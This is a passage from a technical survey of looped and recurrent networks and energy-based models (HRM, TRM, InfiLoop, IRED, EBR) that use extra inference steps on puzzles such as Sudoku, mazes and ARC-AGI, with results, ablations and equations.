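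The addition experiments by Kuo and colleagues show how unreliable training can be. Some runs produced a looped transformer that could add much longer numbers than it had seen in training, which an ordinary 60-layer transformer could not do. Other runs did equally well on the training lengths but failed on slightly longer numbers. Training could therefore find weights for a general method, but nothing in the training data distinguished them from weights that worked only on short numbers.

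This variation persisted even when every run started from the same weights or saw the examples in the same order. Training with more loops let the average run handle longer inputs but also increased the differences between runs. Kuo and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a stopping rule, rewarding it for stopping at depths with low error. On addition, bracket matching and listing the distinct symbols in a sequence, this gave the highest accuracy on long inputs and the smallest variation between runs. They warn that such a rule can also make a model settle consistently on a method that fails on longer inputs.

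Zhang's pointer task had a similar problem. With one chain and one slot, six of ten runs succeeded and four failed, with almost no intermediate results. With eight chains and 16 slots, which should have been more than enough slots, results ranged from near failure to near perfection.

Part of the difficulty may be that training doesn't show the network what its intermediate states should be. Xu and Sato trained their chain-of-thought models on the written steps of a known algorithm, and for some tasks they had to train the looped models on easier problems first. In Zhou and Lu's construction, the training text would contain only every $L$th state of the computation, so the network would have to discover the steps in between. They conjecture that such computations would be harder to learn through ordinary pretraining as $L$ grows, but they have not tested this.

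## Small iterative networks on puzzles: what more steps buy

A network that has learned a general method should be able to solve larger problems than those it was trained on if it runs for more steps. Researchers have tested this mostly on puzzles, because puzzle size is easy to vary and software can check every answer. They use small networks, each trained from scratch for one task.

### Easy problems in training, hard ones in the test

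In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained networks that repeat one block of four layers. The networks are convolutional, meaning each layer updates a position from its near neighbours, so they accept inputs of any size. The researchers compared them with networks of similar depth in which every layer has its own weights.

In the prefix-sum task, the network reads a string of bits and reports at each position whether the number of ones so far is odd. The string 1011 should give 1101. Networks trained on 32-bit strings were tested on 40-bit strings. At a depth of 48 layers, the repeating networks solved 35 per cent of the longer strings and the ordinary networks solved 23 per cent. With more repetitions than in training, the repeating networks solved over 90 per cent. On one 40-bit string, the bits settled in order from the start, much as in a simple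 program that works along the string.

For mazes, the networks trained on grids of 9 × 9 cells with 20 repetitions. They solved about half of the 13 × 13 mazes with 20 repetitions and over 70 per cent with 25. The third task was to find the best move in a chess position. Networks trained on 600,000 puzzles with low difficulty ratings solved more of the higher-rated puzzles when they ran for longer.

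These scores use the answer from the repetition in which the network was most confident. A network could therefore change a correct answer to a wrong one later in the run without lowering its score.

### Overthinking and two remedies

Such losses turned out to be common. When Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) ran these networks far beyond their training depth in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, the answers deteriorated. This is the same overthinking seen in early-exit networks, but it matters more in recurrent networks because large problems require many iterations.

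Their first remedy, recall, feeds the problem into the block again at every repetition, as input injection does in looped language models. Without recall, the network cannot recover any detail of the problem that its state loses.

The other remedy, progressive training, teaches the network to improve a partial answer from any starting point. Suppose the maximum is 30 repetitions. Training might run the block 12 times without computing gradients, then 7 more times with gradients, and score the answer. Both numbers are random, so the network can't learn a behaviour that works only at, say, the fifth repetition. The full loss combines this score with that of an ordinary run of $m$ repetitions:

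$$L=(1-\alpha)\,L_m+\alpha\,L_{\text{progressive}}$$

With both remedies, networks trained on 32-bit strings could handle 512-bit strings. Networks trained on 9 × 9 mazes solved most 201 × 201 mazes, which have about 500 times as many cells. The state settled at a fixed point and stayed there for thousands of repetitions instead of breaking down. *DART* (2026) continues this work, keeping the recurrent architecture and changing only the training.

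These are among the clearest demonstrations that a network can use far more steps than it had in training, but neither prefix sums nor mazes require search. Computing prefix sums requires remembering only one bit. A maze with a single route can be solved by repeatedly blocking dead-end cells until only the route remains. Larger mazes take more rounds, but the procedure never compares two routes. Chess puzzles are more likely to need search, but their ratings measure only how hard people find them, which is weak evidence of how many steps they require.

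### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, applied repeated computation to harder puzzles. (This is a different team from RecurTrace's.) Their model, HRM, has 27 million parameters in two coupled modules, each a transformer with four layers. The low-level module updates its state $z_L$ several times while the high-level state $z_H$ stays fixed. The high-level module then updates $z_H$ once:

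$$z_L\leftarrow f_L(z_L,z_H,x)\qquad\text{several times, then}\qquad z_H\leftarrow f_H(z_H,z_L)$$

Wang and colleagues wanted to keep the state from settling too early, because further steps would then achieve nothing. Each change in $z_H$ gives the low-level module a new context, so its state starts changing again.

In the published version, two low-level updates and one high-level update make a cycle, and two cycles make a segment. A segment runs 24 layers, and the maximum of 16 segments runs 384. After each segment, the model outputs a complete answer, and training scores it and adjusts the weights. The next segment starts from the state the last one reached, but gradients do not flow back into earlier segments. This method, deep supervision, keeps memory use low and trains each segment to improve whatever state it receives.

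HRM learns to halt by Q-learning, a method from reinforcement learning that estimates the eventual reward for each possible action. After segment $m$, a small output head estimates the value of halting, $Q_{\text{halt}}$, and of continuing, $Q_{\text{cont}}$. Before the last permitted segment, the training targets are

$$G^m_{\text{halt}}=\begin{cases}1&\text{if the answer is correct}\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad G^m_{\text{cont}}=\max\big(Q^{m+1}_{\text{halt}},\,Q^{m+1}_{\text{cont}}\big)$$

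Suppose the answer after segment 3 is wrong, and after segment 4 the head outputs 0.8 for halting and 0.6 for continuing. The targets after segment 3 are then 0 for halting and 0.8 for continuing. There is no ponder cost. The model halts when halting has the higher value, except that training sometimes imposes a random minimum number of segments to encourage longer runs.

However, HRM's main scores do not depend on this halting mechanism. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, points out that the model halts early only in training, to move on to another puzzle, and runs all 16 segments at test time. Movahedi and colleagues also found that learned halting in models of this family can fail to adapt to difficulty.

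Wang and colleagues trained a separate model for each of these benchmarks, using about 1,000 original examples:

- Sudoku-Extreme contains very hard 9 × 9 puzzles. A solver program that first eliminates digits by logic still has to backtrack from 22 guesses per puzzle on average.
- Maze-Hard asks for the shortest route through a 30 × 30 maze, where that route is longer than 110 steps.
- ARC-AGI-1 and the harder ARC-AGI-2 show a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid, with two attempts.

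HRM solved 55.0 per cent of the Sudoku puzzles, 74.5 per cent of the mazes, 40.3 per cent of ARC-AGI-1 and 5.0 per cent of ARC-AGI-2. A transformer of the same size, run once, got 0, 0, 21.0 and 0 per cent. The large language models in the comparison also solved none of the Sudoku puzzles or mazes, but they date from early 2025 and are no longer a useful baseline.

On Sudoku, a model trained with at most eight segments became more accurate when it ran for 16. Extra segments made little difference on ARC-AGI. Wang and colleagues attribute this to ARC-AGI solutions needing only a few transformations.

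### Which parts of HRM mattered

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, checked these results in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. On non-public tasks, HRM scored 32 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 2 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. The team then removed or replaced parts of the model.

The two-module hierarchy contributed little. An ordinary transformer with as many parameters, trained with the same procedure, came within about five points of HRM's accuracy. Repeated segments mattered much more. Accuracy rose by 13 points with two segments instead of one, and doubled with eight.

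Most of this benefit came from training with repeated segments rather than from running them at test time. A model trained with up to 16 segments but tested with only one scored over 15 points higher than a model trained and tested with one. Adding segments at test time raised the score much less. Deep supervision had apparently trained the network to reach a good answer in a single segment.

HRM also learns each task's rule during training, rather than inferring it at test time as a person would. At test time it receives only the test grid and an identifier for the task, whose meaning it learned by training on that task's example pairs. It therefore cannot attempt a task whose identifier is new. When ARC Prize trained it on only the example pairs of the evaluation tasks, it still scored 31 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the full training set.

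*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that HRM's successor also depends on the identifier, and solved nothing when the identifier was blank or random. Voting over 1,000 transformed copies of each task added 10.75 points to its first-attempt score. So the ARC-AGI scores are poor evidence for long internal computation. Sudoku is better evidence, because more steps at test time clearly help there.

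### The Tiny Recursive Model

Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) drops most of HRM's machinery but keeps deep supervision. A single network with two layers does the work of both modules. It carries a proposed answer $y$ and a latent state $z$, which serves as working notes:

$$z\leftarrow f(x,y,z)\quad\text{six times, then}\quad y\leftarrow f(y,z)$$

The network runs this procedure three times per supervised step, which amounts to 42 layers, and takes up to 16 supervised steps. Gradients flow through all of the last run, whereas HRM's flow through only the last update of each module. Jolicoeur-Martineau objects that HRM's shortcut assumes the state has reached a fixed point, which is unlikely after so few updates.

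Halting is also simpler. One output learns to predict whether the current answer is correct, so training no longer needs an extra forward pass to estimate the value of continuing. According to *Speed is Confidence* (2026), inference stops as soon as this output is above zero, or after 16 steps.

TRM solved 87.4 per cent of Sudoku-Extreme with 5 million parameters. The table shows how changing one part at a time affected this score:

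| Version of TRM | Sudoku-Extreme (%) |
|---|---|
| Full design | 87.4 |
| Separate networks for $z$ and $y$ | 82.4 |
| Four layers, with fewer repetitions | 79.5 |
| Attention between cells | 74.7 |
| One state instead of $y$ and $z$ | 71.9 |
| HRM's shortened gradient | 56.5 |

The gradient made the largest difference. Larger networks did worse, probably because they overfitted the 1,000 training puzzles. More repetitions during training did not always help either, since a version with 72 layers per supervised step scored 84.2 per cent.

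The version that does best on Sudoku replaces attention with a fixed learned mixing of the 81 cells, but it solved no mazes. The version with attention, which has 7 million parameters, solved 85.3 per cent of the mazes, 44.6 per cent of ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8 per cent of ARC-AGI-2.

Whether a network needs two states is less clear than the table suggests. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) found that a recurrent transformer with a single state slightly outperformed HRM on Sudoku. FPRM, which also has a single state and stops at a fixed point, reached 94.2 per cent.

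### Sudden solutions after long runs

TRM's limit of 16 supervised steps cuts off many runs that would have succeeded. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* ran trained TRMs for 512 steps on 1,000 Sudoku puzzles from a list of the hardest known. Accuracy rose from 59.2 to 87.5 per cent for a model with attention and from 74.4 to 91.9 per cent for one without. The attention model later solved 283 of the 408 puzzles that were unsolved at step 16, half of them by step 62.

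The solution usually came all at once. In 99 per cent of the late successes, the answer state changed more at the solving step than at any earlier step, and barely changed afterwards. On puzzles that remained unsolved, the state kept changing to the end. These puzzles were not rated harder than the others.

*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* describes a similar pattern in HRM. On a single puzzle, the error usually drops quickly at first, stays level for many segments, and then falls to zero almost at once. Puzzles reach this final drop at different times, so the error averaged over many puzzles falls smoothly from segment to segment. This explains how Rodrigues and Kang, who looked at average errors, could describe HRM as refining its solution step by step.

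HRM can fail even on a Sudoku with one empty cell. On nearly complete grids, it kept a correct answer only about 75 per cent of the time. It had trained only on very hard puzzles, so it had seen few states close to a solution. Adding partly solved copies of the puzzles to the training data removed these failures and raised its score on Sudoku-Extreme from 55.0 to 59.9 per cent.

From the sudden solutions and the spurious fixed points, the researchers concluded that HRM guesses, settling in whichever stable state is nearby. If so, more attempts from different starting points should help, and they did:

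| Method | Sudoku-Extreme (%) |
|---|---|
| HRM, one attempt | 55.0 |
| Ten saved versions from the same training run | 64.2 |
| Nine copies of each puzzle with the digits relabelled | 73.2 |
| Both | 85.4 |
| Both, with partly solved puzzles added to training | 96.9 |

Relabelling swaps digits throughout the grid, for example every 3 with every 7, without changing the puzzle's logic. In each case, the final answer is a majority vote among the attempts that halted.

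Others have found that the first attempt to halt is a good one to trust. According to *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026), Dillon reached 97 per cent accuracy by running several models and taking the answer from the first to halt. *Thinking with Looped Flows* (2026) also improved accuracy on Sudoku and mazes by combining several runs.

### InfiLoop: keeping earlier results

In *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026) tried to make a single long run more reliable. They attribute failures in long runs to latent overthinking, in which later updates overwrite correct parts of the latent state. In most looped networks, each loop's output replaces the old state, so one bad update can destroy earlier progress.

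When TRM was retrained with attention and run for 72 updates, its accuracy peaked at 62.2 per cent after 468 layers and fell to 58.1 per cent after 1,872. Of the initially blank cells that were filled correctly halfway through the run, 20.9 per cent became wrong at least once in the second half.

Their own network, InfiLoop, has TRM's nested loops and 7 million parameters, but it moves the state only part of the way towards each new output:

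$$D_t=e_t+\beta D_{t-1}\qquad\qquad \gamma_t=\frac{e_t}{D_t}\qquad\qquad h_t=(1-\gamma_t)\,h_{t-1}+\gamma_t\,z_t$$

Here $h_t$ is the state, $z_t$ is the block's new output, $\gamma_t$ is the step size, and $e_t$ is a positive weight that a learned scorer gives that output. $D_t$ adds up the weights of all outputs so far, and $\beta$, a learned number below 1, makes older ones count less. The network needs to store only the current totals, so memory use doesn't grow with the number of loops.

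Suppose $\beta$ is 0.44 and every earlier output had a weight of 1. $D$ then approaches $1/(1-0.44)$, or about 1.79, and $\beta D$ is 0.79. A new output with a weight of 1 moves the state 56 per cent of the way towards it. The figure is 39 per cent for a weight of 0.5 and 91 per cent for a weight of 8.

The trained network behaved much like this example. The step size averaged about 0.40 before a puzzle was solved, jumped to 0.91 at the solving update, and then fell to 0.56. On puzzles that stayed unsolved, it remained low. The scorer gave the highest weights to outputs that decoded to a correct grid and lower weights to outputs with more wrong cells, although its training included no signal of which outputs were correct. Removing the scorer cut accuracy from 90.9 to about 84 per cent, so smoothing the updates alone provides much of the benefit.

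The table compares these small networks on the four benchmarks, in per cent:

| Model | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 55.0 | 74.5 | 40.3 | 5.0 |
| TRM with attention | 74.7 | 85.3 | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| FPRM | 94.2 | 87.0 | 47.5 | 6.2 |
| InfiLoop | 97.9 | 87.4 | 49.1 | 13.6 |

*Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* lists a diffusion model with a persistent hidden state at 99.90 per cent on Sudoku, above InfiLoop, which previously held the highest score.

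Li and colleagues also tested how far accuracy rises with depth, using a fixed sample of Sudoku puzzles and longer inner loops than in training:

| Layers run | InfiLoop's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 936 | 86.5 |
| 1,872 | 90.9 |
| 3,744 | 92.4 |
| 24,960 | 92.74 |

InfiLoop was trained with 504 layers and remains stable in its longest run, which is about 50 times as deep. Accuracy is still rising beyond 20,000 layers, but the last 21,000 layers add only a third of a percentage point. With 1,872 layers, InfiLoop solved all the puzzles with 45 to 51 empty cells and 59.5 per cent of those with 60.

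The evidence that TRM overthinks is weaker than the evidence that InfiLoop is stable. In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, the attention model solved 875 puzzles. It never lost the solution to 859 of them, and it recovered the other 16 by step 512. A likely reason for the disagreement is that Li and colleagues ran TRM with 12 inner updates per cycle instead of the six it normally trains with, while the other study left the cycle unchanged. In Li and colleagues' own longer test, TRM reached 83.65 per cent at 24,960 layers, which doesn't fit a simple decline with depth.

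### Training with random stopping points

InfiLoop stabilises long runs by changing the connection between loops. Kuo and colleagues instead changed how many loops the network runs in training. In many of their runs, the looped transformer trained with one loop per input symbol. A network trained this way can learn to rely on the link between input length and loop count, and fail when either goes beyond the training range.

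Choosing the number of loops at random, within five of the input length, weakened this link. It also reduced the differences between training runs, kept each network accurate over a wider range of loop counts, and made its predictions stop changing after fewer loops. Widening the range to ten either side of the input length lowered accuracy.

Learned stochastic stopping, which is trained by reinforcement learning, replaces the fixed range with a distribution that depends on the input. During training, a small output head assigns a probability to each possible number of loops. The network samples a number from this distribution and computes the loss after that many loops. An extra term keeps the distribution from narrowing to a single number. At test time, the network runs the most probable number of loops.

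Like progressive training, this discourages behaviour that works only at one particular loop. But these experiments used tens of loops, not thousands, and stability did not guarantee a good method.

### Propagation, guessing or search

More steps clearly help on these puzzles. Several groups have found large gains, some of which extend far beyond the training depth. But the Sudoku results are weaker evidence that networks learn general methods than the early maze results, because HRM, TRM and InfiLoop were trained on puzzles as hard as the test puzzles, and only the number of steps was new. These models also need separate training for each benchmark, and HRM's trouble with puzzles that have only one empty cell shows how narrow the learned method can be.

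A rising accuracy curve also doesn't show what the extra steps do. They may carry out constraint propagation, in which each deduction makes others possible. In Sudoku, for example, if a row lacks only 4 and 7, and one blank's column already contains a 4, that blank must be 7 and the other must be 4. Harder puzzles need longer chains of deductions, so more steps would solve more of them without any guessing. Simple propagation is probably not enough for Sudoku-Extreme, where a solver that uses it still has to make many guesses, but a network could learn stronger deduction rules than that solver has.

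Repeated guessing fits the timing of the solutions surprisingly well. If each step after step 16 had the same 1.5 per cent chance of reaching the solution, half of the eventual successes would come by step 62, and the middle half would fall between steps 35 and 108. In the 512-step experiment, the median was also 62, and the middle half fell between steps 33 and 130. The guesses would have to be well informed, since randomly filling in 50 or more cells would practically never work. The puzzles still unsolved at step 512 would also need a much lower chance of success per step.

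HRM's intermediate Sudoku grids alone do not show that the network uses information from a failed attempt when choosing the next one, as search would require. Wang and colleagues thought the grids resembled depth-first search because the model appeared to try digits and backtrack at dead ends, but a network that drifts between wrong stable states would also fill in digits and later change them.

The benefit of relabelling puzzles is also consistent with search. A conventional solver that tries digits in the order 1 to 9 may solve one version of a puzzle quickly and another slowly. If its steps were limited, it too would solve more puzzles by attempting several versions of each.

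InfiLoop's scorer comes closest to one component of search, because it favours better candidates and removing it lowers accuracy. But the scorer only determines how much of each new output goes into the state, which does not show that the network keeps track of rejected alternatives or chooses which one to try next.

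## Energy-based models: inference as minimising a learned energy

InfiLoop's scorer affects how far the state moves in each loop, but another part of the network proposes the move. In an energy-based model, a learned score determines the direction of every move. This score is the energy, $E_\theta(x,y)$, which is low when the candidate answer $y$ fits the input $x$ ($\theta$ stands for the network's weights). The model starts from a random candidate and moves it downhill at each step:

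$$y_{t+1}=y_t-\alpha\nabla_yE_\theta(x,y_t)$$

Here $\nabla_yE_\theta$ is the gradient of the energy with respect to the candidate, and $\alpha$ is the step size. Each step changes the candidate and keeps the weights fixed, whereas ordinary training uses gradient descent to change the weights.

### One valley and two

Suppose the answer is a single number and the energy is $E(y)=(y-3)^2$, which is lowest at 3. Its slope is $2(y-3)$. If gradient descent starts at 0 with a step size of 0.25, the slope is −6 and the first step leads to 1.5. The slope there is −3, so the second step leads to 2.25. Each step halves the remaining distance. A step size of 0.5 would reach 3 in one step, while a step size of 1 would jump between 0 and 6 forever.

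Now add a second, shallower valley:

$$E(y)=\min\big((y-3)^2,\;(y+1)^2+1\big)$$

The best answer is still 3, where the energy is 0. But starting from 0, the same rule now gives −0.5, then −0.75, and continues towards −1, where the energy is 1 and the slope is zero. Every start below 0.875 leads towards −1 instead of 3, however many steps the model takes.

Adding random noise to each step can move the candidate out of a local minimum, although from −1 it would have to move 1.875 to the right. Restarting from random points is simpler. If the starting point is equally likely to be anywhere between −4 and 4, 39 per cent of descents reach 3. With five descents, the chance that at least one reaches 3 is 92 per cent, and comparing the final energies shows which ones did.

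A model can therefore use extra computation to take more steps on one candidate or to try more candidates. More steps can finish a descent that stopped too early, but without noise they can't escape a poor local minimum. Extra steps also add serial depth, whereas separate candidates can run in parallel.

### Training through the descent

Du, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Minimization*, introduced a method called IREM. During training, it runs a few steps of descent, compares the final candidate with the correct answer, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The weights affect the candidate only through the slope of the energy, so this requires second derivatives. For the first step,

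$$\frac{\partial y_1}{\partial\theta}=-\alpha\,\frac{\partial^2E_\theta}{\partial\theta\,\partial y}$$

Training with only a few inference steps can put the energy's minimum in the wrong place. Suppose the energy is $(y-\theta)^2$, with a single weight $\theta$, and training runs two gradient steps of size 0.25 on $y$, starting from 0. The result is $0.75\,\theta$. If the correct answer is 3, training sets $\theta$ to 4, and the two steps reach 2 and then 3. A third step would reach 3.5, because the minimum is at 4.

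IREM counters this by starting some training runs from earlier results, which it stores in a replay buffer. A run that starts at 3 should also end at 3, which moves the valley towards the correct answer. On a shortest-path task, the buffer cut the error from 0.049 to 0.029. Computing gradients through only the last step then reduced memory use to a third without increasing the error.

At test time, IREM stops when the energy no longer changes. Trained with five minimisation steps on graphs of up to 10 nodes, it had a shortest-path error of 0.027 on graphs of that size and 0.046 on graphs of 15 nodes. The error of a single-pass network rose from 0.123 to 1.409. IREM worked less well when answers were discrete, such as digits, because computing a gradient requires a continuous candidate answer.

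Du and colleagues argue that energies should be easier to learn than solutions, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Their example is 3-SAT, which asks for true-or-false settings that satisfy a long list of short conditions. An energy that counts the violated conditions is quick to compute, but under a standard conjecture, finding a satisfying setting takes exponentially long in the worst case. Minimising the energy takes about as long, as they acknowledge, so the descent has to do the hard computation instead of the network.

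### From smooth landscapes to sharp ones

Du, Mao and Tenenbaum (2024), in *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Diffusion*, avoided training through the descent. Their method, IRED, adds random noise $\epsilon$ to a correct answer $y$ and trains the slope of the energy to match that noise, so that a step downhill removes it:

$$L=\big\lVert\nabla_yE_\theta\big(x,\sqrt{1-\sigma_k^2}\,y+\sigma_k\epsilon;\,k\big)-\epsilon\big\rVert^2$$

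A second term in the loss raises the energy of corrupted answers above that of correct ones. IRED learns ten energies, indexed by $k$, one for each noise level $\sigma_k$. Heavier noise makes the energy smoother by merging small valleys. The descent starts on the smoothest energy and uses each result as the starting point for the next, sharper one.

Du and colleagues trained IRED on Sudoku puzzles with 31 to 42 given digits and also tested it on harder ones with 17 to 34. The table shows the percentage solved:

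| Method | Puzzles like those in training | Harder puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | 66.1 | 10.3 |
| IREM | 93.5 | 24.6 |
| RRN, a recurrent network | 99.8 | 28.6 |
| IRED | 99.4 | 62.1 |

On the harder puzzles, taking several steps on each energy instead of one raised the score from 45.1 to 59.7 per cent in a version without the second loss term. Extra steps helped much less with inverting matrices, where going from 10 to 40 cut the error on harder problems by about 2 per cent.

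### Energy-Based Transformers

*Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models. The candidate is a set of probabilities for the next token. A transformer takes the candidate and the preceding text as input and outputs an energy, and a few steps of descent on that energy turn random probabilities into a prediction. Training backpropagates through the whole descent, as in IREM's original form, but used only two or three steps because longer descents made training unstable.

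The models had 6 million to 708 million parameters, not counting vocabulary vectors. As the amount of training text grew, their error fell at a rate up to 35 per cent higher than that of ordinary transformers. This advantage in rate was slight when the number of parameters or total compute grew instead. In one matched comparison, the energy-based model still had a worse perplexity on its training distribution (33.4, compared with 31.4 for the ordinary transformer), although it did better on three of four other datasets. Gladstone and colleagues expect energy-based models to outperform ordinary transformers at the scale of leading models, but this extrapolates to about 1,000 times as much data.

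Training with this method takes a lot of computation. For a model with $N$ parameters, ordinary training takes about $6N$ operations per token, $2N$ for the forward pass and $4N$ for the backward pass. A descent step adds another $4N$ for the second derivatives, for a total of $10N$. The sequence is twice as long because it contains a candidate for every real token. Each step therefore takes about $20N$ operations per real token, 3.3 times the usual amount, and training with two steps takes 6.7 times as much.

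At test time, extra computation improved the energy-based model's perplexity by up to 29 per cent on text unlike the training data. The ordinary transformer gained nothing, but it had no way to use more computation on a single token. The comparison also leaves out chain of thought, the usual way to use extra computation, because models this small did not benefit from it.

The next table shows how training choices affected these gains on a test of matching brackets. The figures are percentage improvements in perplexity:

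| Training method | More steps | More steps and more candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 7.2 | 18.7 |
| Without noise | 17.2 | 17.0 |
| Without a replay buffer | 14.8 | 17.8 |
| Without random step sizes | −1.5 | 0.2 |
| Without a random number of steps | 0.0 | 9.7 |

Varying the step size mattered most, probably because a model trained with one fixed schedule can learn a landscape that works only for that schedule, like the valley at 4 in the earlier example. Noise made single descents less effective but gave the best result when the model also compared candidates. Gladstone and colleagues say this is because noise makes training explore more of the landscape.

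Energy-Based Transformers did badly when one input had many good answers. Asked for a picture of a giraffe, they often produced a blurred mixture of training images. Training through the descent tends to form one broad energy valley around the correct answers. If −1 and 3 were both correct, the valley's lowest point could be at 1, which is incorrect. *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis* (2026) shows that another training method can work for images. This method lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of images that the model's own sampler produces.

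### Energy-Based Reasoners

In *Energy-Based Reasoners*, Chen, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) used the puzzles that HRM and TRM made popular. (This is not the Chen who worked on Dynamic Nested Depth.) Their model, EBR, performs gradient descent on a latent state rather than on the answer itself, and a final layer decodes the state into a grid. Each step runs a two-layer transformer forwards to compute the energy and backwards to compute its gradient.

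With 1.8 million parameters, EBR solved 99.4 per cent of Sudoku-Extreme with one candidate and 99.9 per cent with the best of five, chosen by energy. The corresponding scores on Maze-Hard were 87.4 and 88.3 per cent. The maze benchmark accepts only one labelled route, but if every shortest route is counted as correct, EBR's single-candidate score is 94.1 per cent.

To discourage states from settling on wrong answers, EBR's training turns the state's average relative change over the last steps, $r$, into a score between 0 and 1:

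$$p=\sigma\Big(\frac{\delta-r}{\kappa}\Big)$$

The loss pushes $p$ towards 1 when the answer is correct and towards 0 when it is wrong. On Sudoku, $\delta$ is 0.25 and $\kappa$ is 0.05, so a state with $r=0.15$ has $p=0.88$. The loss is then 0.13 if the answer is correct and 2.1 if it is wrong. Removing this loss term reduced single-candidate accuracy from 99.0 to 45.3 per cent.

Replacing the energy-minimising step with an ordinary learned update lowered accuracy to 60.1 per cent. That comparison kept the rest of EBR's training method. This method may not suit a looped network, since TRM reached 87.4 per cent with its own training method.

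The next table shows what steps and candidates each contribute on Sudoku-Extreme, in per cent solved. A segment is 21 steps of descent:

| Candidates | 8 segments | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.04 | 96.83 | 98.74 | 99.41 |
| 3 | 98.21 | 99.37 | 99.73 | 99.85 |
| 5 | 99.15 | 99.69 | 99.84 | 99.90 |
| 8 | 99.57 | 99.81 | 99.89 | 99.92 |

Eight candidates with 8 segments each use as much total compute as one candidate with 64 segments and are about equally accurate, but when run in parallel they need only 168 sequential steps instead of 1,344. Parallel attempts can thus replace most of the serial depth on this task. The attempts are far from independent, though, evidently because some puzzles are much harder for EBR than others. If each 8-segment run had the same 8 per cent chance of failing on every puzzle, three runs would all fail on only 0.05 per cent of puzzles, but the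 best of three failed on 1.8 per cent.

Most runs can also stop early. When Chen and colleagues ended each descent once the slope was close to zero, the average run fell from 64 segments to 5.6 with no loss of accuracy. Stopping early with eight candidates took 0.61 trillion operations per puzzle. EqR, another looped network, needed about 210 trillion to reach 99.8 per cent, because it ran 128 candidates for 64 iterations each.

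### Adding constraints together

Many puzzles consist of small rules that apply in many places. Oarga and Du (2025), in *Generalizable Reasoning through Compositional Energy Minimization*, trained an energy for a single rule and added up copies of it to cover a whole puzzle:

$$E_{\text{total}}(y)=\sum_kE_\theta(x_k,y_k)$$

Here $y_k$ is the part of the answer to which rule $k$ applies. In *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, Dai and Du (2026) describe this sum as a logical AND, since the total is low only where every term is low. A larger puzzle adds more terms.

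One test was the eight-queens problem, which asks for eight queens on a chessboard with no two in the same row, column or diagonal. Oarga and Du trained an energy on the rows of one solved board, then summed it over rows, columns and diagonals. The summed energy has many local minima that are not solutions. For example, if one constraint is satisfied at x = −1 or x = 3 and another only at x = 3, the sum is lowest at 3 but can still have a local minimum near −1.

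To escape such dips, the method moves 1,024 candidates at once. Before each downhill step, it redraws the whole set from the current candidates, choosing each with a probability proportional to $e^{-E}$, and adds noise. A candidate with an energy of 1 is therefore 7.4 times as likely to be copied as one with an energy of 3. The method produced 97 valid boards in 100 attempts, compared with 41 for the best competing method trained on the same single board.

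*Convex Compositional Reasoning Models* (Roketlishvili, Semenov and colleagues, 2026) instead removed the false valleys by restricting each rule's energy to be convex, or bowl-shaped. The sum of convex energies is also convex, so descent cannot get stuck above the lowest energy.

The drawback is that in a convex energy, the midpoint between two equally good answers is at least as good as either. Suppose two neighbouring countries need different colours. Red–blue and blue–red are both correct, so making each country half red and half blue must score at least as well, although it isn't a valid colouring. Roketlishvili and colleagues break such ties with a small random tilt and sometimes use several starts. These techniques don't guarantee a valid answer, and a method that always found one quickly would solve problems that most theorists believe have no fast solution.

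### Low energy, wrong answer

Descent can also give a wrong answer when it reaches the minimum of the learned energy, if that minimum is not at the correct solution. Du and colleagues found that some of IRED's failures were invalid Sudoku boards with a lower energy than the true solution. Oarga and Du warn that summing many energies can create such errors even when each energy is accurate for its own rule.

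An early version of EBR had this problem with mazes. Its energy was a sum over cells, and the cells on the route contributed negative amounts, so a detour, which has more cells, could have a lower energy than the shortest route. Chen and colleagues fixed this by forcing every contribution to be positive, which they could do because they knew what a good route looks like.

Comparing more candidates makes such errors more likely to surface. Suppose each descent has a 30 per cent chance of reaching the correct answer and a 1 per cent chance of reaching a wrong answer with an even lower energy. If the model keeps the lowest-energy result of $n$ descents, its chance of being right is

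$$0.99^n-0.69^n$$

This is 30 per cent for one descent, 88 per cent for ten and 37 per cent for a hundred. Gladstone and colleagues saw a mild form of this in models trained on little text, where choosing among ten candidates was sometimes worse than choosing between two, but the problem shrank with more training. On Sudoku, EBR chose among up to eight candidates nearly as well as if the answer were known, so its energy seems to contain few such traps there.

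### Is descent a form of search?

By the definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, these models come closer to being optimizers than any looped transformer described so far. The energy is an explicit objective, and the model adjusts its candidate to lower it. The designers wrote this process into the inference procedure, so no one has to look for it inside the weights. For the same reason, it does not make the network a mesa-optimizer, just as TreeQN's built-in tree did not.

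However, energy descent alone is a weak criterion. *Transformers as Intrinsic Optimizers* (Ren, Ouyang et al., 2025) proves that an ordinary attention layer performs one step of gradient descent on an energy if its vectors all have the same length and its value matrix is a multiple of the product of its query and key matrices. That energy measures how far a token's vector is from transformed versions of other tokens' vectors, not whether an answer is correct, so lowering it need not bring the model closer to a solution.

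EBR and IRED have energies trained to reflect correctness, and they meet most of the conditions for open-ended internal search. EBR's number of steps varies with the puzzle, and both models can run for more steps than in training, using the extra steps to revise a candidate and solve more puzzles. But a single descent never compares two candidates, because it follows the gradient at its current position, which contains no information about a lower minimum elsewhere.

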